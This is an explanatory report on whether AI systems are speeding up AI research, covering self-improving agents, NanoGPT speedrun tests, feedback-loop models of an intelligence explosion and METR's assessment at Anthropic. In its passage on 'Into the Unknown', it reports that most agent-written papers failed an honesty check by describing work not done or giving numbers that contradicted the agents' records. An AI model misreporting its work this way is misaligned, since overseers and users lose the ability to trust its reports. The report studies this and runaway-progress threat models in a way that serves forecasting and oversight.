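The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search with a more direct measure, the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. Live-SWE-Agent (2025) rewrites its own tools while it works on a task.

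The original system is also limited because agents cannot change how it manages the archive or picks parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains across several domains.

Nobody has clearly shown that any of these systems improves faster in later rounds than in earlier ones. Sunehag's criterion for recursive gain would require later improvements to take less work than comparable earlier ones, or to be larger for the same work. A direct test would give an early agent and a late one the same code to improve, with the same budget. Comparing final scores cannot replace this test, because a system can reach a high score through many rounds even if each round improves it less than the last.

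### Searching for better ways to train models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, applies a similar search to algorithms. A Gemini model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two of its results. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of code used in training Gemini 23% faster, and it recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power through better scheduling.

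AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so using it to speed up Gemini's training creates a feedback loop, but a weak one. Google reported a 1% reduction in Gemini's total training time. By Amdahl's law, the improved code must have taken up only about 5% of that time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that.

In July 2025, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* reported that ASI-Arch's agents had run 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 network designs that the paper described as state of the art. The number of such designs grew roughly in proportion to compute, which the paper called the first scaling law for scientific discovery.

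Critics rightly called this overblown. A running count of successes can only rise, and a straight line means only that successes arrived at a steady rate, here about one per 190 GPU-hours. It doesn't show that later designs were better than earlier ones, or that the system was getting better at finding good designs. The experiments also used small models. And among so many candidates, some will beat the baseline by luck.

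Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is simpler. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for about five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the error falls. In about two days, it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, an average of roughly half a percent each. Karpathy had not found them himself, but he said they were not groundbreaking research. Most adjusted existing settings, and some only changed the random seed, a change that is unlikely to help anywhere else.

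The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, lets us compare AI agents' improvements with people's. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by 2026. As of April, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents. Two of these, which Cunningham and Shetty describe as standard programming improvements, cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, the hand-designed optimizer that Celo2 later borrowed from, cut it by 21% when its inventors introduced it to the contest.

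### Easy improvements go first

Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach the whole tree, though slowly. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left is

*λ*e^(−*hx* − *ay*) + (1 − *λ*)e^(−*hx*),

where *λ* is the share that agents can reach, *x* and *y* are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *h* and *a* are how fast each finds apples. The table assumes that agents can reach 30% of the apples and find those ten times as fast as people do (*h* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.5 per $1,000).

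| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | 12% |
| $2,000 | 10% | 19% |
| $5,000 | 22% | 28% |
| $7,000 | 30% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 39% | 30% |
| $40,000 | 86% | 30% |

Agents outperform people until the budget reaches almost $7,000. Running the agents twice for $5,000 gains less than double what one run does, because the second run adds only about two points. A laboratory that could hire both would do best to spend about $2,700 on agents and the rest on people, because after that point each extra dollar would gain more if spent on people.

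In this model, a new agent that can reach half the tree brings a single jump of up to 20 points, after which progress returns to the pace that people set. Most growth models instead treat AI as a lasting boost to the pace of research. Even with single jumps, overall progress may look smooth, because companies release new AI models often and human discoveries open up further easy improvements.

A self-sustaining loop is possible if the improvements an agent finds also make it better at finding more. Each round of improvements must then increase that ability enough for the next round to be larger. This depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agent's current ability, which is hard to know in advance. The low-hanging-fruit model also defines an easy improvement as one the agent can find, so it predicts nothing about a particular agent until someone has measured that agent's ability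 to find improvements.

### What agents can buy on NanoGPT

In July, METR (2026) proposed such a measurement, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a group of people would achieve the same improvement. In the table it is just under $7,000, which includes the cost of experiments and of running the model.

METR first estimated how much human work goes into the NanoGPT contest. Two leading contestants recalled about 140 hours of work on six records, which together cut the training time by 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and calculated that each 1% cut took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. The cost per 1% hardly changed as contestants brought the training time down from three minutes to one and a half. The estimate leaves out a lot of thinking; one contestant reported about 500 hours of background work over a year.

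METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but repeated timing showed that their gains were noise. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1%.

At METR's rate, these gains equal two or three days of human work. Cunningham and Shetty guessed in April that agents could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of human work to a well-optimized algorithm. Part of the difference may be that the starting record already included improvements found by agents, which left fewer easy ones to find.

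The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Dividing each horizon by that cost gives the speed-up at the point where the agent matches people.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Speed-up there | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Speed-up there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

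The horizons more than quadruple between the second and third rows, but the speed-ups barely change. Both agents had found nearly all their gains after spending a few thousand dollars, as the apple-picking model predicts. METR thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but a cheaper set-up would probably bring the same gains sooner rather than larger ones.

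Some of the gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but rejected a change that stopped training part of the network just before the target, because that change was tuned too closely to the target.

The choice of starting point can also distort such tests. When METR started from a 2024 record, models reused later improvements from their training data, so METR excluded those runs. METR also cautions that the results cover agents working alone, and that people working with agents might do much better.

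### Research questions without a score

A speedrun gives an agent a number to improve, but much research involves deciding what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces shadow evaluations to test whether agents can do this kind of research. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper about it. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's paper like a conference submission.

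Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it has encountered before. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to produce a paper. The original authors scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

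The agents handled the engineering well, repairing crashing servers and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those in the original work, but they abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. On the second question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the detector could not work. Both runs spent less than half of their model budget.

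AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the human experts later raised, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new. If AI can judge research better than it can produce it, laboratories could use those judgements as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

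Kirgis and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 rewrite the agent's program after pilot runs, with limited success. Claude made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none fixed the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine could test every edit on dozens of bugs, but here a single test took days and needed an expert to grade it. Self-modification is likely to be much slower when feedback takes this much time and expert work.

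A second run on the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in its "ultra" setting, had most of the same problems. This time the agent used real data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began testing its chosen solution at scale.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their own team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the expert reviews so that others can check their interpretation, but withheld the detailed logs for one of the two questions because the original paper on it is not yet public.

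Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but this did not happen.

No shadow evaluation of newer models has appeared, though Kirgis and colleagues plan to run one on models including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Other studies offer less direct evidence. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed five papers by autonomous agents. One considered all five good enough for a workshop, and the other considered none good enough for a main conference. Both rated the papers higher for correctness than for novelty. These reviews may be generous, since the AI reviews in the shadow evaluations were milder than the experts'.

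*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on natural science. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

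GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have raised its score. The share of papers meeting every condition was zero for all nine agents, so a forecaster who tracked only that share would miss any progress on individual conditions.

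## How strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate

An agent that cuts 1.5% off a training run improves AI research a little. Whether many such improvements make progress accelerate depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up research on the next model. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of this feedback as a number, with progress accelerating if it is above one. Their figures put it at a little over 0.5, but some published estimates of the same inputs would put it above one.

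### Elasticities and loops

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If discoveries have an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to researchers, 1% more researchers make about 0.5% more discoveries, and quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries.

Cunningham and colleagues begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They apply it to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when a laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Matching GPT-2's prediction error took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, for example, so on that measure *A* rose 700-fold. With *L* researchers, new improvements arrive at the rate

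*L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*,

where *λ* is the elasticity with respect to researchers and *φ* the elasticity with respect to the efficiency already achieved. Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate. If *φ* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate. Growth is steady when *φ* is 1 and accelerates when it is higher. In traditional industries *φ* is well below 1, and studies of software and AI have also put it too low for acceleration.

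AI that helps with research adds a second feedback path, because higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models find more improvements. The strength of this path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total feedback is the sum of the two paths' strengths. Suppose the first path has a strength *φ* of 0.4. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes models capable enough to find 0.3% more improvements, the total is 0.7 and growth slows. If they find 0.7% more, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, although neither path would be strong enough alone.

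To connect the model to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experiments and AI labour into one quantity, research effort, which takes the place of *L*. Effort responds to capability with elasticity *u*, and capability responds to efficiency with elasticity *q*, so growth accelerates if *φ* + *λuq* is above 1. Subtracting *φ* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *φ* gives

*r* × *u* × *q* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*).

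This *r* is the return to research that Ho and Whitfill estimated.

### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

When efficiency grows steadily, *r* equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They estimate *q* from the relation between training compute and the ECI, assuming that better algorithms raise the index just as extra compute does. Tripling either compute or efficiency adds about seven points to the index. They measure capability as *e*^ECI, which makes *q* about 6.5.

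The condition then becomes *u* > 1/6.5, meaning that each ECI point must increase research effort by more than about 15%. Each tripling of efficiency adds seven points, and achieving the next tripling in the same time takes three times the effort. Progress therefore keeps its pace if a seven-point gain triples research effort, and accelerates if it more than triples it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

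The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. A loop strength of 1 would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

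Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But their value for *r* could be too low, because the threefold growth in efficiency covers only pretraining. Estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold. The table applies their formula to these alternatives. The last row shows the result if research effort is growing fivefold a year.

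| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effort | Threshold per ECI point | Loop strength, 4× uplift | 2× uplift | 1.4× uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The feedback loop passes the threshold only with the highest estimates of both algorithmic progress and uplift. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the loop is still too weak, but its estimated strength varies more than tenfold across the table.

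The least certain input is *u*, which measures how strongly research effort responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. Staff surveys measure how much AI helps with human tasks, but research also needs compute for experiments. Another way to estimate *u* is from spending. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, *u* is the share it spends on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures how well more capable models substitute for more copies. An estimate based on a 2023 study puts that number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend over half its research budget on running models to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget would fall just short.

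No laboratory publishes that share, and it is changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight ECI points, the recent figure would be about 17%, slightly above the threshold.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

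A loop can pass the threshold long before anyone notices. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related condition from a model that includes the time each improvement takes to reach the next system. Gains amplify when the ratio

*χa*/*σ*

is above 1. Here *a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and release, and *σ* is how much harder the same gain makes further research. Suppose a step forward makes research 3% harder, and AI's help could make it 5% more productive. If 80% of the benefit gets through, research gains 4% and loses 3%, so the ratio is 1.33 and the effect of the step grows. If only half gets through, the ratio is 0.83 and the effect fades.

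The share of AI contributions that pass checks and are adopted, *χ*, depends on the whole organisation, not on how autonomous the AI is. It can be high in a laboratory whose staff check and adopt contributions efficiently, and low even for a fully autonomous system if most of its work fails the tests.

In the basic model, hiring more people or buying more compute does not change the ratio, because a faster laboratory gains benefits and uses up easy ideas at the same increased rate. Rapid progress may therefore come from a growing budget, so it is not sufficient evidence of self-amplification. This also applies to METR's finding, discussed in *Iron Makes Iron*, that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before.

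Rapid progress isn't necessary either. The table uses a ratio of 1.2, so gains amplify. It shows how long a small lead over the expected path takes to double according to Burtsev's equation. At the slow pace, progress makes research about 10% harder each year.

| Pace of research | Doubling time, six-month development cycle | Doubling time, three-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 37 years | 36 years |
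| 10 times faster | 5.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 100 times faster | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Unlimited | 1.9 years | 1.0 years |

At the slow pace, amplification would be barely noticeable for decades. At the fastest pace, the length of the development cycle limits progress, so only shorter cycles or a higher ratio would speed it up further. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also emphasizes generation time.

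Burtsev also simulates a research approach whose opportunities eventually run out. Capability starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Burtsev chose the 24 years in the first row to match expert surveys and assumed most of the other settings, so the differences between rows matter more than the dates.

| Highest ratio reached | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
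|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Feedback that never comes close to the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, so feedback can matter even at a loop strength of 0.56. In the last three rows, the ratio drops below 1 again as capability nears its limit, and only a new research approach that raised the limit could restart the amplification.

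Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.4 times as large at its rival. Neither laboratory amplifies its own gains, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. An estimate based on one company's productivity could miss the gains at its rival.

### Temporary spurts and narrow skills

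A feedback loop that starts above the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very probably help with some parts of model training more than others, and that this will cause growth spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, which is close to the 50% maximum set by Amdahl's law. At the start, making the process 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%, so the loop has lost over four-fifths of its strength.

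A spurt can also end because there is little room left to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, it can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making models more efficient to run, and less in designing new kinds of network, where a real test requires a lot of compute for training. A forecaster who measured the strength of the feedback loop during a spurt and assumed it would last would predict far too much progress.

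As Chalmers's argument allows, acceleration may also be limited to the narrow skills that help find better algorithms, and not extend to broader skills such as judgement in unfamiliar situations. Suppose total feedback is 1.1, so efficiency accelerates. If each 1% gain in efficiency weakens its effect on broader skills by 0.3%, the figure for those skills is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, and their growth slows.

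Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably cover mathematics, games and much of programming, where computers can check results. It could still spread to other fields if, for example, an AI system working on benchmarks discovered an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

### Why published estimates differ

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the loop for a laboratory where AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency there roughly doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so *u* × *q* equals 1 and the condition reduces to *r* > 1. They compared the pace of software progress in several fields with the growth in human researchers, and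 concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, so full automation could start an intelligence explosion.

This is compatible with a loop strength of 0.56 in laboratories where people still do much of the research. Full automation would put the loop exactly on the threshold if *r* has the value that Cunningham and colleagues use. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give a similar result.

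Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated how much progress would follow in many cases, drawing the returns to research, the initial speed-up and how far software is from its limits from ranges they considered plausible. They estimated about a 60% chance that software gains compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they compress more than ten. Critics objected that forty pages of modelling made crude guesses look precise. The objection applies to the exact percentages, but the simulations do show that an explosion could be large and still end after a few years' worth of progress.

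The futurist Ramez Naam wrote in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. In the earlier table, a 1.4-fold uplift at the standard growth rates gives a strength of 0.14, so Naam's estimate differs from that of Cunningham and colleagues by no more than the staff surveys differ from each other.

Naam draws on OpenAI's records of its internal research tasks. The company's models succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. Based on its ECI score, GPT-5.6 Sol should have an 80% horizon of around four hours, 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the two figures are for different tasks. The gap is a good reason not to infer research autonomy from benchmarks, but it is less informative about the strength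 of feedback, because researchers who often have to correct a model may still get much more done with it.

The blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes two more positions. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to master AI research as quickly as it mastered mathematics, because in both fields it can check results and practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work each week as a person. How much progress that work produced would depend on the other inputs research needs.

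### Compute for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI labour multiplies while compute stays fixed, the extra researchers may have little compute to test their ideas.

The feedback loop weakens when labour grows but compute does not, as the formula for research speed in the discussion of underdetermined records shows. When the two inputs are in balance, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research speed. After a thousandfold increase in labour with no extra compute, another 1% adds 0.33% if *ρ* is −0.1, 0.20% if it is −0.2, and 0.06% if it is −0.4. The strength of a loop that started at 1.5 would fall to 1.0, 0.6 or 0.2 respectively.

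Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour replaces compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They looked at how four leading laboratories changed their mix of staff and compute as the relative prices changed. In one version of the analysis, labour and compute were good substitutes. In a second version, which accounted for frontier experiments growing along with the largest models, each input was of little use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

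The two versions reflect a disagreement about what researchers need. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, so a laboratory with fixed compute could run more experiments every year. But if researchers need to test ideas at the size of the largest models, the number of useful experiments barely rises. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy first test, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

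### Algorithms that need scale

Compute may also limit how much a discovery helps. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the past improvement in algorithms helped large training runs far more than small ones. The main example was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

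The usual assumption is that capability depends on efficiency (*A*) multiplied by training compute (*T*). Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, in which capability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. Suppose both start at 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten under the usual assumption, but adds nothing under the alternative until *T* also rises. In that case, a breakthrough by automated researchers might not raise capability until the laboratory has new data centres.

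Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research effort tripled each year, *r* would be about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 at the frontier, so even a fully automated laboratory would fall short of the threshold. The finding is a serious problem for estimates of *r* that assume all past progress is available at any scale.

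Cunningham and colleagues reply that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more compute. If compute stopped growing, laboratories would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. The NanoGPT contest gives this some support, since contestants made one small training run over 20 times faster in about two years. However, some of that gain came from faster code and from changes that suit only the contest's target. Nobody has shown that a similar effort would keep making small models more capable for long.

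### Too many researchers at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that most growth models put no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. A second factory can double output by making the same product as the first, but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

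Trammell therefore adds a second input, parallelisation technology, which covers anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. The scarcer input sets the pace. If a laboratory runs 1,000 times as many agents but can coordinate only 30 times as many, its effective research effort rises 30-fold. What happens next depends on how fast coordination improves:

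- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technology being researched, an explosion happens more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make it climb indefinitely.

Historical estimates of *r* can't distinguish between these cases, because the number of researchers has rarely grown fast enough for coordination to be the main limit. The estimates can still help rule out an explosion, because if *r* is below 1, the software loop does not explode in Trammell's model either.

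Some of the constraint comes from experiments, since the steps of a training run must happen in order, and extra chips allow more runs without making each one much shorter. The rest comes from coordination. AIs doing research have advantages there, because copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but not to remove the limit. Developers may also learn to make copies more varied, which would reduce the duplicated ideas that Lambert expects. Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers, for instance by making each one smarter.

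Experiments to date suggest that adding agents brings steeply diminishing returns. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Yet many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Large groups may therefore still produce breakthroughs where they can check their work. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a task such as the NanoGPT contest for a fixed time. Repeating this with better coordination tools would show how quickly the useful group size can grow.

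### Loops through chips and revenue

All three limits apply to a feedback loop in which AI improves only software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds loops in which AI designs better chips and helps produce more of them. These loops would start more gradually, but they could keep accelerating after software progress had levelled off because they would supply the compute that software progress lacked.

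More capable models also bring in revenue that pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this channel to the software loop, so a software loop of 0.56 could pass the threshold if revenue contributed another 0.45. Laboratories' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still finance most of their spending. For now, the strength of this channel therefore depends largely on how investors respond to more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues list that response among the things nobody has credibly estimated.

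## Whether progress at the laboratories has already sped up

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress, and the speed-up should show in recent records. The most important records are public benchmark scores for models from many developers and the internal data that Anthropic opened to METR in 2026.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test on public data. It tracks four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs.

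They tried eight curves on each. The slowest was a straight line, meaning constant progress, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) and one for all others. The rest were a line with at most one bend and four smooth curves that accelerate at different rates.

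The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest models and measured its errors on models from the next six months. Then they added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. This tests how well each curve extrapolates, but only six months ahead.

The pair of lines predicted best on three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

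Epoch AI's researchers could not determine the new growth rate, because on each measure several accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, and their forecasts differ widely. If an index now rises 15 points a year, a straight line adds 45 points in three years, while a curve whose pace grows by half each year adds 71. Fitting the pair of lines also requires knowing that a new type of model has arrived. A forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have drawn the second line, because there were no reasoning models to fit it to.

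The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

Time horizons have kept to the faster pace since then. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks for 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The predicted slowdown had not arrived, but the two figures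 show no further speed-up among public models, as far as estimates from different sets of tasks can be compared.

Progress on real work may be different. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Evidence for a second, more recent acceleration comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's investigators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also read internal surveys and held about 15 interviews. METR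 took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Anthropic had itself published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

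Other choices of method and data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, who summarised the findings for 80,000 Hours, says almost every version gave a figure near two.

Based on the scores and everything else METR had seen, most of its staff on the project now think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. They had reason to expect a smaller speed-up. Research gets harder and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would normally require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

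METR says the estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks that a computer can check, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and because AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in benchmark scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

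Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, which is its biggest weakness. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and which conclusions were affected. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too.

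METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. So "about twice" is an informed opinion, even for a reader who trusts METR completely. Outsiders have argued over the AECI estimate, which is the only measurement they can debate in any detail.

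### One large step or a steeper slope

Ord reads the scores differently, and Rodriguez calls the argument the strongest pushback she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for such a jump, the underlying pace is only about 1.4 times the earlier one.

A year of scores cannot easily settle this. Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory's index had been rising by one point a month and stood at 150 when something changed. In one scenario, the index then rises by two points a month. In the other, it rises by 1.4 points a month, and a large training run adds five points at once in month 6.

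| Months since the change | Pace doubles | Step of 5 points, pace of 1.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 156.0 | 154.2 | 1.8 |
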